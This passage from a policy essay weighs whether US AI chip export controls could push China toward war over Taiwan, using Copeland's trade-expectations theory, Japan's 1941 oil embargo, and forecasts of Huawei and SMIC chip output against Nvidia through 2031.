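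In Responsible Statecraft's *What if China is not rising, making it more dangerous?* (2022), a reviewer who had long taught a course on the two world wars objects that Brands and Beckley picked one of many explanations for 1914 and 1941. Plenty of the others have little to do with fear of decline. Trigkas adds that people have been wrongly forecasting China's decline for decades. Gordon Chang's 2001 book predicted a collapse by 2011, and in 2011 Chang said he was off by only one year.

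The evidence is also weaker than "none of them mellowed" suggests. If expansion includes buying foreign real estate, almost any large country will expand. The theory's claim about war rests mainly on the five violent cases, and countries that were still growing fast have started wars too. Showing that slowdowns cause war would require comparing slowing countries with fast-growing ones.

An interview in Tufts Now (2026) also suggests a reason for a peaking power to be careful. Germany recovered from its defeat in the First World War within 20 years, and the Soviet Union recovered from devastation to become a superpower, because their economies and populations were growing fast. China's population is aging and its workforce is shrinking, which might make its leaders hurry but would also make it harder for the country to recover from a defeat.

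### Trade expectations

Scholars have long disagreed about whether trade prevents war. Liberals say it does, because war would destroy valuable trade. Realists, who see world politics mainly as a struggle for power and security, reply that depending on foreigners makes a state vulnerable and may tempt it to seize what it needs. Dale Copeland of the University of Virginia argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that either side can be right. In his account, the outcome depends on trade expectations, meaning leaders' beliefs about their future access to foreign goods and markets, rather than on present trade.

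An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a country rates having no foreign trade at all as 0 and steady trade as 10. Losing trade after its factories have come to depend on it rates −20, because the country must then rebuild them. If its leaders think trade will continue with probability p, peace is worth

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

Peace is worth 7 at p = 0.9 and −5 at p = 0.5, although the country imports the same amount today in both cases. If war is worth −10, leaders will prefer it once p drops below one third. Suppose instead that the country can make most of what it needs, so that losing trade is worth only −5. Peace is then never worth less than −5, so leaders will not prefer war even if they are certain that they will lose trade.

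On this theory, chip denial is dangerous if it convinces Chinese leaders that they will lose something they cannot do without, and if they think force would get it back. A limited restriction would be much less dangerous if they expected it to be temporary or thought they could overcome it with their own chips.

Copeland examined 40 periods of crisis or war between 1790 and 1991 and reported support for the theory in 86.7 percent of cases. Benjamin Fordham, in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016), objects that the sample contains only crises, wars and the years leading up to them. It omits great powers that stayed on good terms, such as Britain and the United States after 1896. The figure therefore measures how often worries about trade were present when crises or wars broke out, not how often such worries lead to them. If great powers had grown pessimistic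 about their trade prospects 40 times and a crisis had followed 26 times, chip denial would be alarming. If they had grown pessimistic 400 times, the same 26 crises would amount to a rate of 6.5 percent.

Gartzke (2017), in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War*, raises the problem of reverse causation. States likely to fight tend to stop trading with each other, so the rivalry may cause both the lost trade and the war. This is a serious problem for arguments about chips, because Washington restricted them out of concern about China's military. Gartzke also complains that Copeland says too little about where leaders' beliefs about trade come from, which the theory needs to explain if war depends on those beliefs. Patrick Shea, another reviewer in the 2016 roundtable, asks how far ahead leaders look. A leader concerned with the next three years might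 see only a chip shortage, while one who looks 15 years ahead might see a Chinese chip industry.

### Which theory fits China

The first two theories treat a country's power as a single quantity that rises or falls, but parts of China's power have been moving in different directions. Beckley wrote in 2023 that China was building warships faster than any country since the Second World War, and it has an enormous manufacturing base, but American export rules hold back its compute. Neither theory includes a way to combine these effects, but their combined effect on China's chance of success in a war over Taiwan determines whether it gains by waiting. If new ships and missiles added three percentage points a year to that chance and American AI took away two, Chinese leaders would still do better to wait. If the numbers were reversed, the chance would fall each year and they would have a reason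 to attack sooner.

Copeland's theory fits this mixture better, since a country can be rising in most respects and still fear losing one vital import. It also explains why export rules might matter more than the overall balance of power. But the theory predicts little unless we know what Chinese leaders expect, and American policy has given them reasons for conflicting expectations. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) describes both governments rapidly escalating trade and technology restrictions in 2025 and then negotiating to roll them back. Washington loosened its chip rules in January 2026 and tightened them again in November. Chinese officials might conclude that Washington will always agree to sell chips eventually, or that they can never rely on it.

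### Copeland's comparison of chips with oil

In 2020 the writer Steve Blank, quoted by Defense Priorities, said that controlling advanced chipmaking might prove to be like controlling the oil supply in the twentieth century. Copeland turned this comparison into an argument about war in August 2022, two months before the first chip rule.

Copeland (2022) wrote in *When Trade Leads to War* that China relied on Taiwan for more than 90 percent of its high-tech chips. He thought its whole prospect of catching up with the United States depended on them, just as Japan's position in the 1930s had depended on oil that the Americans and British controlled. If Chinese officials suspected that Washington would cut off Taiwanese chips, he argued, they might take the island at once to avoid long-term economic decline. To show that this was not far-fetched, he cited a prominent Chinese economist who had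 said in June 2022 that China should seize Taiwan's chip plants if the United States imposed sanctions like those on Russia.

Copeland did not think war was likely, as long as Washington was careful. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei that August, Beijing fired missiles and banned Taiwanese farm products but left the chip trade alone. An invasion could wreck the chip plants and bring sanctions that would devastate China's economy. He advised the Biden administration to assure Beijing that it would keep getting chips from Taiwan, even if it could not buy the Dutch machines for making them. The first chip rule went against this advice for AI chips, though China could still buy many other kinds of chip from Taiwan.

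### How Japan decided on war

By 1940 Japan had been fighting in China for three years. It produced less than a tenth of the oil it used and bought about 80 percent of it from the United States. In 1940 it imported about 37 million barrels. ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII* notes that the Great Depression had made imported oil, coal and iron ore very cheap, which helped Germany and Japan rearm but left them dependent on foreign suppliers.

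Washington cut Japan's supplies in stages. In July 1940 it began requiring licenses to export the best scrap iron and aviation gasoline of 87 octane or higher. Japan bought 86-octane gasoline instead, which its planes could use, much as Chinese companies later bought the slower chips that Nvidia designed to comply with American limits. That autumn the United States stopped selling Japan scrap iron and steel. President Franklin Roosevelt did not yet embargo oil, partly because he feared that Japan would respond by seizing the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

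On July 2, 1941, Japan's leaders met in the presence of the emperor and resolved to move into southern Indochina, even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. When the troops moved later that month, Roosevelt froze Japanese assets. Japan could still apply to buy some oil, but American officials released no money to pay for it, and sales had stopped by August. Historians still disagree about whether Roosevelt meant the embargo to be total. Britain and the Dutch authorities joined in, and Japan lost nearly nine tenths of its imported oil and about three quarters of its foreign trade.

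Japan had roughly 50 million barrels of oil in storage. On July 31 Admiral Nagano Osami, the chief of the naval staff, told the emperor that the stocks would last two years in peacetime and 18 months in war, so if war was coming it had better come soon. When the emperor asked about the prospects, Nagano could not promise victory. By October he was telling his colleagues that the navy burned 400 tons an hour, which is about 25 million barrels a year, half the stock.

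The decisions followed quickly:

- **September 6:** The leaders agreed to finish preparing for war by late October, and to decide on war if talks with Washington showed no promise by early October.
- **October 16:** The prime minister, Konoe Fumimaro, resigned after failing to arrange a meeting with Roosevelt. General Tojo Hideki replaced him, and the new cabinet reviewed whether Japan could simply endure the embargo.
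- **November 5:** The leaders set December 1 as the deadline for diplomacy.
- **November 20:** Japan offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil and an end to the freeze.
- **November 26:** The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, replied with terms that included leaving both Indochina and China. A Japanese carrier fleet set out for Hawaii at about the same time.
- **December 1:** The leaders approved war, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and Malaya within the week.

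Japan's decision to go to war fits Copeland's theory well. Its leaders expected never to get their oil back on terms they could accept, and they went to war to take the oil fields in the Dutch East Indies. But the order of events also supports Gartzke's objection, since Japan chose to expand southward before the embargo, which was a response to that expansion. Fordham adds that political assassinations in the 1930s helped put uncompromising men in charge. Many of them thought Japan would probably lose, but went to war anyway because they would not give up its standing as a great power. Other leaders facing the same oil shortage might have withdrawn from China.

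Even with plenty of oil, Japan's leaders would have had reason to hurry, because their navy was losing ground to the American one. In 1940 Congress had ordered an enormous expansion of the US Navy. Japanese planners calculated that their fleet was about 70 percent as large as the American one in 1941, and that it would be down to about half by 1943 and 30 percent by 1944.

### Where chips differ from oil

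Unlike the oil a navy burns, the chips in a data center are not used up. If Washington had stopped every sale to China in 2022, the chips already there would have kept working for years, and the AI models trained on them would have lasted indefinitely. A country that got no new chips and lost 10 percent of its compute each year to breakdowns would still have 59 percent of it after five years. But if a rival started level and doubled its compute every year, the first country would by then have less than 2 percent as much as the rival. Chip denial can therefore leave China far behind without ever forcing its military to stop operating, which is what Japan faced as its oil ran out.

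Japan had also lost most of its trade before it attacked, so it had little trade left to lose. China has kept most of its trade, and Copeland himself argues that the fear of losing it deters an invasion. Attacking Taiwan to secure chips would endanger nearly all of China's other imports, including the oil it brings in by sea.

Chip production would be harder to capture than oil was. Dutch and Allied crews sabotaged many of the oil installations in 1942, but Japanese engineers restored the region's output to about three quarters of its prewar level in 1943. A fab depends on foreign machines, parts and chemicals that an invader could not expect to keep receiving. Even with oil, capturing the source did not restore Japan's supply, because American submarines sank so many tankers that the oil reaching Japan peaked at around 15 million barrels in 1943, well under half what it imported in 1940.

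In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) discuss why a state weaker than its rival might start a war for economic reasons. One explanation, which they take from Van Evera, is that a weak state may seize resource-rich land when attacking is easier than defending. Japan overran the poorly defended Dutch East Indies in about three months, but Taiwan is a much harder target.

Japan, like China today, was developing a domestic substitute for what it was denied, though comparisons of the two cases usually overlook this. In 1937 its government planned to make about 14 million barrels of synthetic fuel a year from coal by 1943, but it managed less than a tenth of that. Planners reviewed the program in the autumn of 1941 and concluded that expanding it would take too long and use too much steel. The belief that the substitute would not be ready before the oil ran out pushed Japan toward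 war. Chinese leaders appear more confident in their domestic chips. Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium on Trade* describes Beijing as focused on replacing American chips even though Chinese technology companies still depend on some of them. Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200 in 2026 also suggests this confidence. If China's chip program stalled badly, its position would be much closer to Japan's in 1941.

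The American shipbuilding program may be a better parallel to the AI gap than the oil embargo. It threatened Japan with relative decline, as a growing American lead in compute threatens China, without depleting anything Japan already had. But Japanese admirals knew what a battleship could do and roughly when each new American one would be ready. Chinese planners would have to guess how much military strength a lead in compute brings and how soon their own fabs could narrow that lead.

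## How far behind Chinese chipmaking is, and the forecasts to 2031

The closing-window argument starts from the claim that the AI gap, measured in compute, will grow as long as chip denial lasts. Forecasts mostly support this until about 2028. China will probably make many more AI chips each year, but Nvidia's output is growing too, from a far higher base. After 2028 the forecasts are much rougher, and China could start to catch up in relative terms.

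Most forecasts compare Huawei with Nvidia, because each is its country's leading AI chip designer and both publish plans for future chips. Huawei is held back by how finely its fabs can print circuits, how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it can get, and how much compute it gets out of each chip.

### Lithography and China's fabs

Chips calculate with tiny switches called transistors, and packing them more densely gets more compute from the same area of silicon. China's leading chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. It prints with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a wavelength about 14 times longer. Its best DUV machines are immersion machines, which hold a thin layer of liquid between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image. For features too fine for one exposure, SMIC prints the same layer in several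 passes, a method called multipatterning. Each extra pass takes time, adds cost and increases the risk of misaligning the pattern.

In a 2026 study of Huawei's prospects, the research group Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, at 113 million transistors per square millimeter. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, reaches about 224 million. Epoch AI expects both companies to improve and TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense through 2030. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) covers a July 2026 teardown of a Huawei phone processor, which also showed that SMIC's density was still improving but that its chips were much less efficient than foreign ones.

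Defects land on the silicon more or less at random, so the share of good chips falls exponentially with their area. If a fab gets 70 percent good chips at 137 square millimeters, the size of one Huawei phone processor, it would get about 12 percent (0.70 raised to the power 800/137) at 800 square millimeters, close to the largest chip a fab can print. This is why TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged N+3 good enough for phones but not for large AI chips.

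Huawei has responded by making its dies, the pieces of silicon in a chip, smaller. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, joins two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 joins two of about 400. At the defect rate in the example, that change would raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent. SMIC doesn't publish its real yields. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cited reports of less than 50 percent for SMIC's 7-nanometer process (the name of a chip generation, not a measurement), against 90 percent at TSMC. Yields this low make Ascends expensive, but Huawei can still produce them with enough subsidy.

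Analysts disagree about whether SMIC can make enough dies. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that SMIC's advanced capacity would reach 45,000 wafers (the silicon discs that dies are cut from) a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this estimate conservative and calculated that Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to get millions of Ascend dies. But Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, see SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate problem for Chinese designers than chip design. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC was using 93.7 percent of its total capacity, including older processes. Both sides could be right if Huawei gets the wafers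 it needs and smaller designers don't get enough.

### China's attempts to build its own lithography machines

China is trying to build its own EUV machine. According to a Reuters investigation summarized by TrendForce (2025), engineers finished a prototype in early 2025 using parts from older ASML machines. It generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

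By August 2026 the prototype had not exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. One difficulty is the light source. One Chinese team converts 3.42 percent of its laser energy into EUV light, and a commercial machine needs about 5.5 percent. Another team has reached around 100 watts of EUV light, while ASML's sources deliver roughly 600.

In the autumn of 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, unveiled its own light source and promised to bring it to market within three to five years. Experts quoted in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that the announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Ahn has yet to hear of anyone using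 a less advanced lithography machine that China announced a few years ago in mass production. In April, The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) reported a similar view, that mass production before 2030 was highly unlikely.

China is closer to replacing the DUV machines it already uses. According to Tom's Hardware, a state-owned company planned to build about five immersion machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, whereas ASML ships about 130 a year. The first few are for testing, and many of their critical parts come from Japan. Chinese fabs depend less on foreign suppliers for other equipment. In 2025 they bought 35 percent of their tools from Chinese makers, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, but only 18 percent of their lithography tools.

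China's slow progress in lithography leaves it exposed to further controls. The MATCH Act would bar new sales of immersion machines and stop ASML from servicing those already installed at SMIC and several other Chinese companies. Every advanced chip China now makes depends on those machines, so a service ban could cut its current output. The ban on EUV sales, by contrast, only limits how far its fabs can improve.

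### Memory

HBM is the tightest limit on Chinese AI chips in the mid-2020s. Patel and colleagues point out that in its 2025 trade negotiations with Washington, Beijing asked for looser controls on HBM, not for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. Chinese negotiators evidently also saw HBM as the bottleneck.

Chinese companies anticipated the December 2024 HBM controls and stockpiled. Patel and colleagues put their purchases at about 13 million stacks, including 7 million that Samsung supplied in the month between the rule's announcement and enforcement. The full stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

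The main domestic supplier is CXMT, China's largest memory maker. In October 2026 it was preparing to make small quantities of HBM3E, a generation that foreign companies already sell, though in tests CXMT's version performed more like the older HBM3. Only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's output worked. SK Hynix, the market leader, gets about 70 percent, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). Starting production with such a low yield makes commercial sense only if customers are desperate, and they seem to be. Chinese buyers were paying several times the normal price for HBM from unofficial channels, and in September Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent. A headline in Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests that CXMT could reach mass production in 2027.

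Huawei has also found a way to use less HBM. Its Ascend 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones. This works tolerably well when an AI model processes a user's request, which takes a lot of calculation for each piece of data. It works less well when the model generates its answer, because the chip must then fetch the model's contents from memory repeatedly. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues called such memory unsuitable for leading models and predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Huawei now looks likely to make about 1.5 million that year, half of them 950PRs.

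### Performance per chip

Huawei's Ascend 950DT, the version with HBM, does about half as many calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The B300, Nvidia's strongest Blackwell chip, is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT when both work with numbers stored in very few bits, as AI models increasingly do.

Chinese chips had been catching up. Blablová and Rahman found that the best Western chip was around ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018, but only three times as fast in mid-2025. Some of that progress came from TSMC, which made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that reached Huawei in violation of export controls. Many of them went into the 910C. Huawei's next chip, the 950, had to rely much more on SMIC. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire noted that Huawei itself planned for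 the 950 to have less total processing performance than the 910C.

McGuire expected Nvidia's best chip to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI gets a similar figure, 17.5, by comparing Nvidia's Rubin with Huawei's Ascend 950. Huawei has since moved the release of its next chip, the 960DT, forward by three quarters to the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Huawei says the 960DT will be twice as powerful as the 950, which would reduce Rubin's lead to about ninefold. That is still more than the sevenfold gap of 2026. Making a chip in large numbers is also harder than launching it, and Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that Huawei admitted at the event where it announced the new date that supply could not keep up.

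Huawei does better on other comparisons. If a 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 offers about 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar, but the two chips can move about the same amount of data to and from memory per dollar. Huawei also wires more chips together. It planned to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips in late 2026, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72. But the chips in such a large system cannot all exchange data at full speed at once, so keeping them busy takes very good software, and Huawei's is less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

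### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output mostly from its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It started with the number of wafers that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, devote to HBM, then allowed for defective stacks and the five months it takes to turn a wafer into a finished chip. It assumed that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, and divided this memory by the amount in each Ascend to get a number of chips. It then added the Ascends that Huawei could make with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, or without HBM.

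The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates for each kind of chip. The last two columns convert them to H100-equivalents using the chips' published speeds.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM bought or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
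| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | | 870,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's share is therefore

880,000 / 23,000,000 ≈ 0.038

or a little under 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and its average chip has about 15 percent as much compute. Even at the favorable ends of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei would reach only 6 percent.

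More than 40 percent of Huawei's compute in the table depends on foreign HBM, most of it from a supply that will soon run out. Epoch AI inferred the smuggling figures from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls them highly speculative. But smuggling accounts for too little of Huawei's output to change the comparison with Nvidia much.

McGuire reached a similar result a year earlier, assuming that Huawei would make one million AI chips in 2026 in the median case and two million in the aggressive case. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million is halfway between the two. In the aggressive case, Huawei's compute fell from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In the median case, it fell to 1 percent by 2027.

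The forecasters' agreement is weaker evidence because they share some of their data. Both rely on the companies' published plans, and Epoch AI takes its wafer figures from SemiAnalysis. If SemiAnalysis has misjudged how fast CXMT can grow, Epoch AI's projections are wrong too. McGuire and SemiAnalysis also argue for keeping strict export controls. But even if Huawei's output were three times Epoch AI's estimate, it would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

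### Projections to 2030

Epoch AI's main case for 2028 assumes that every AI chip Huawei makes uses Chinese-made HBM. In that case, Huawei produces about one million H100-equivalents, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output, which rises to nearly 100 million.

This case tests what Chinese HBM alone can support. It isn't the most likely outcome, because half of Huawei's chips in 2026 use other memory. Huawei plans no more such chips through 2029, but that could change if HBM stays scarce.

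Smuggling HBM would narrow Huawei's gap with Nvidia but not close it. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

The outlook for 2030 is better for China because its memory makers are expanding quickly. In an optimistic scenario, the country starts two million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and devotes 30 percent of them to HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Epoch AI calculates, very roughly, that Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is between half and four fifths of what Nvidia is making in 2026, and 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia might make in 2028. If Nvidia doubled its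 output between 2028 and 2030, Huawei would make 6 to 9 percent as much as Nvidia in 2030.

Even in the optimistic scenario, Huawei does not catch up by 2030. But its output would be at least 13 times its 2026 level, which could matter a great deal to a government that wants enough compute for particular purposes and does not need to match the Americans.

### Stacked logic after 2030

Huawei's main plan for making more powerful chips without EUV is to stack layers of transistors, a technique it calls LogicFolding. A manufacturer bonds two layers together, which fits more transistors into each square millimeter of chip area without making them smaller. Signals can also take short vertical paths between the layers instead of long ones across the chip. Huawei wants to use 5-nanometer-class transistors to match the density of a 1.4-nanometer process by 2031.

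Huawei says its first partly stacked phone chip, from 2026, had 54 percent more transistors per square millimeter than its predecessor. The first Ascend AI chip to use the technique is due in 2030.

An AI chip is much harder to stack than a phone chip. It draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, so removing the heat is a serious problem. Stacking also lowers yields, because both dies have to work. At the yields in the earlier example, two randomly chosen phone dies would both work 49 percent of the time, but two 800-square-millimeter AI dies would both work only 1 to 2 percent of the time. Huawei could avoid much of this waste by testing dies before bonding them or by using smaller ones. It would still need two good dies where it now needs one, which would put more pressure on SMIC's capacity.

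Export controls do not cover most of the bonding machines, and China has large packaging companies with long experience. Orders suggest that Chinese companies are preparing. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. But export controls do cover some of the tools for adding a third layer, and the 2031 target may require a third layer.

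Nvidia plans to stack its chips too. Its Feynman generation, expected in 2028, will reportedly use two layers made with TSMC's 1.6-nanometer process. That would give it over 500 million transistors per square millimeter, compared with about 137 million for Huawei's Ascend chip of the same year. Huawei aims for 400 million on its phone chips in 2031. LogicFolding could therefore make Chinese chips much better without letting them overtake American ones.

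### Why some forecasts look much better for China

The investment bank Bernstein projects that China's supply of AI chips could exceed domestic demand by 2028, according to Zuhair's *China's AI Chip Output Is Expected to Far Exceed Domestic Demand*. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports another bullish analyst forecast. Both compare China's chip supply with its domestic demand, which is not what Epoch AI and McGuire measure, so the forecasts don't necessarily contradict their findings.

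Demand in a market forecast means the chips that Chinese companies will buy at the going price. At $20,000 for a 950DT, an H100-equivalent costs about $40,000, and matching Nvidia's 2026 output would cost more than $900 billion. No one expects Chinese companies to spend that much, so Huawei and its Chinese rivals could meet all the demand while China remained far behind in compute. Market share is an even poorer measure of compute, because if Beijing blocked every foreign chip, Chinese chipmakers would have 100 percent of the market however few chips they made.

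The main disagreement is over how fast demand will grow. McGuire expects it to rise exponentially as AI models need more compute, leaving China shorter of chips every year. In 2025, American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in data centers as their Chinese competitors, and McGuire thinks this was mainly because the Chinese companies couldn't get chips. If so, they would order more as soon as more were available, and demand would stay ahead of supply. Bernstein's date depends on demand staying fairly modest, and the price increases of 2026 show that supply was still well short of demand.

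The forecasts also count different sources of chips. One from early 2026 covered all the chips China would acquire that year, including imports and smuggled chips. Its central estimate was 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90 percent chance of the total falling between 150,000 and 600,000. One B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, so the central estimate is about 800,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H200s made up about 60 percent of that, and Beijing later refused most of them. Huawei's Ascends made up a quarter, or 200,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than a fourth of Epoch AI's later estimate. In the early 2026 forecast, the HBM shortage severely limits Huawei, while Epoch AI's figure includes the many Ascends that need no HBM.

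Smuggled Nvidia chips may be more important than any of the production forecasts imply. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports, based on SemiAnalysis's data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If these were all H100s, each needing about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of servers and cooling, there would be roughly a million of them. That is more compute than Huawei will make in 2026, though the smuggling probably took several years.

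Comparing Huawei with Nvidia also leaves out the rest of each country's industry. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI compute made in China, so adding the other Chinese designers would raise the country's total by about a quarter. But Nvidia uses only about half of the world's HBM, and much of the rest goes into chips for other American companies, so a comparison of the two countries would probably look no better for China.

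### Which gaps are growing, and the dates for self-sufficiency

Epoch AI treats Nvidia's lead over Huawei in total compute as its lead in memory supply multiplied by its lead in compute per gigabyte of memory. This assumes that Huawei uses only Chinese HBM.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times | Narrowing |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times | Widening |
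| Compute produced in the year | About 200 times | About 100 times | Narrowing |
| Difference in H100-equivalents produced | About 23 million | Nearly 100 million | Widening |

China's own industry is thus catching up in relative terms, though the absolute gap is growing. But Huawei's actual output in 2026 also includes chips made with foreign or non-HBM memory, which cut Nvidia's lead to about 26 times. If Huawei lost those memory sources, the lead would grow to about 100 times by 2028, even with rapid growth in Chinese memory production. The first premise of the closing-window argument is therefore strongest for the next two years or so. The relative gap could be shrinking again by 2030 if the memory makers meet their targets.

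Self-sufficiency is different from parity with the United States. China could make all the AI chips it needs and still have a small fraction of American compute. If it made those chips at home but relied on foreign machines, it would not be self-sufficient. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, finds that Chinese fabs making older kinds of chips are now full and profitable, but that the gap remains in lithography, high-end measuring tools and the most advanced processes.

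The dates that people give for self-sufficiency refer to different parts of it:

| Step | Date | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT mass-produces HBM3E | Possibly 2027 | Tom's Hardware |
| Chinese AI chip supply exceeds domestic demand | Possibly 2028 | Bernstein, in Zuhair |
| The EUV prototype produces working chips | 2028 (official target) or 2030 | Reuters' sources, in TrendForce |
| A Chinese EUV light source goes on sale | 2029 to 2031 | Langdao Silex, in Jo |
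| Stacked phone chips match 1.4-nanometer density | 2031 | Huawei, in Epoch AI |
| China has a viable EUV machine | Probably after 2036 | Experts in Jo |

Epoch AI and McGuire give no date for self-sufficiency. Epoch AI says only that Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030, and McGuire's figures for total compute stop at 2027. Bernstein gives the earliest date for self-sufficiency in AI chips as a whole, 2028, but Chinese fabs would almost certainly still be using ASML's machines then. To do without foreign tools, China would need large numbers of its own DUV machines, built with Chinese parts instead of Japanese ones. It could manage without EUV if it accepted weaker and more expensive chips. Planned Chinese output of 20 immersion machines in 2027 equals about two months of ASML's production, so China's AI chip industry looks unlikely to stop depending on foreign tools before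 the 2030s.

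## Whether fewer chips would leave China lastingly weaker

The closing-window argument works only if a chip shortage gives China worse AI models, those models make it weaker in a war or a negotiation, and the weakness lasts. Chinese models trail American ones, but by much less than the gap in chips would suggest. Whether that lag makes China weaker, and for how long, depends on how powerful AI becomes and how fast armies adopt it.

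### From compute to model quality

Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average. It measured how long it took for a Chinese model to match an American model's overall score on a range of tests. If Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, trailed by seven months, it was about as capable as the best American model of December 2025. The true lag could be longer, because these comparisons leave out models that American companies have built but not released.

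A large gap in compute can produce a short lag because developers keep finding ways to get the same quality from less compute. Suppose that the leader can put k times as much compute into its best model as the follower can, and that the compute needed for a given quality falls by a factor of g each year. The follower then matches the leader's model after

lag in years = log k / log g

Suppose, as an invented example, that American companies have ten times as much total compute as Chinese companies, but Chinese companies devote twice as large a share of theirs to training their best model. Then k is 5. If g is 10, the lag is 0.70 years, or a little over eight months. If chip denial made k ten times larger, the lag would grow by only one year, to about 20 months. The formula assumes that Chinese developers learn of each improvement as soon as American ones do. Published research and distillation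 (training a model on another model's outputs) help them do so.

Compute matters much more directly once a model exists. If two countries have equally good models, the one with ten times as many chips can run about ten times as many AI agents to write software, look for flaws in an enemy's networks or analyze satellite images. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might be unable to compete even if it had the same models as the United States, because it has less compute to run them on. The country with more chips can also serve more businesses and run more of the experiments that lead to better models.

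Those experiments could eventually widen the model gap. As AI agents take over more AI research, the country that can run more of them should improve its models faster, which would make its agents better researchers. A lag of a few months would also matter more if progress sped up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a forecast that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a country seven months behind would be behind by nearly six years of progress at the old rate. The short lag of 2023 to 2025 is therefore weak evidence about a period when AI does most of the research.

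### From better models to military strength

James Fearon, whose 1995 article explains why a weakening state might fight, discussed AI in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. RAND, an American research organization, and Perry World House, a center at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the volume. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as people.

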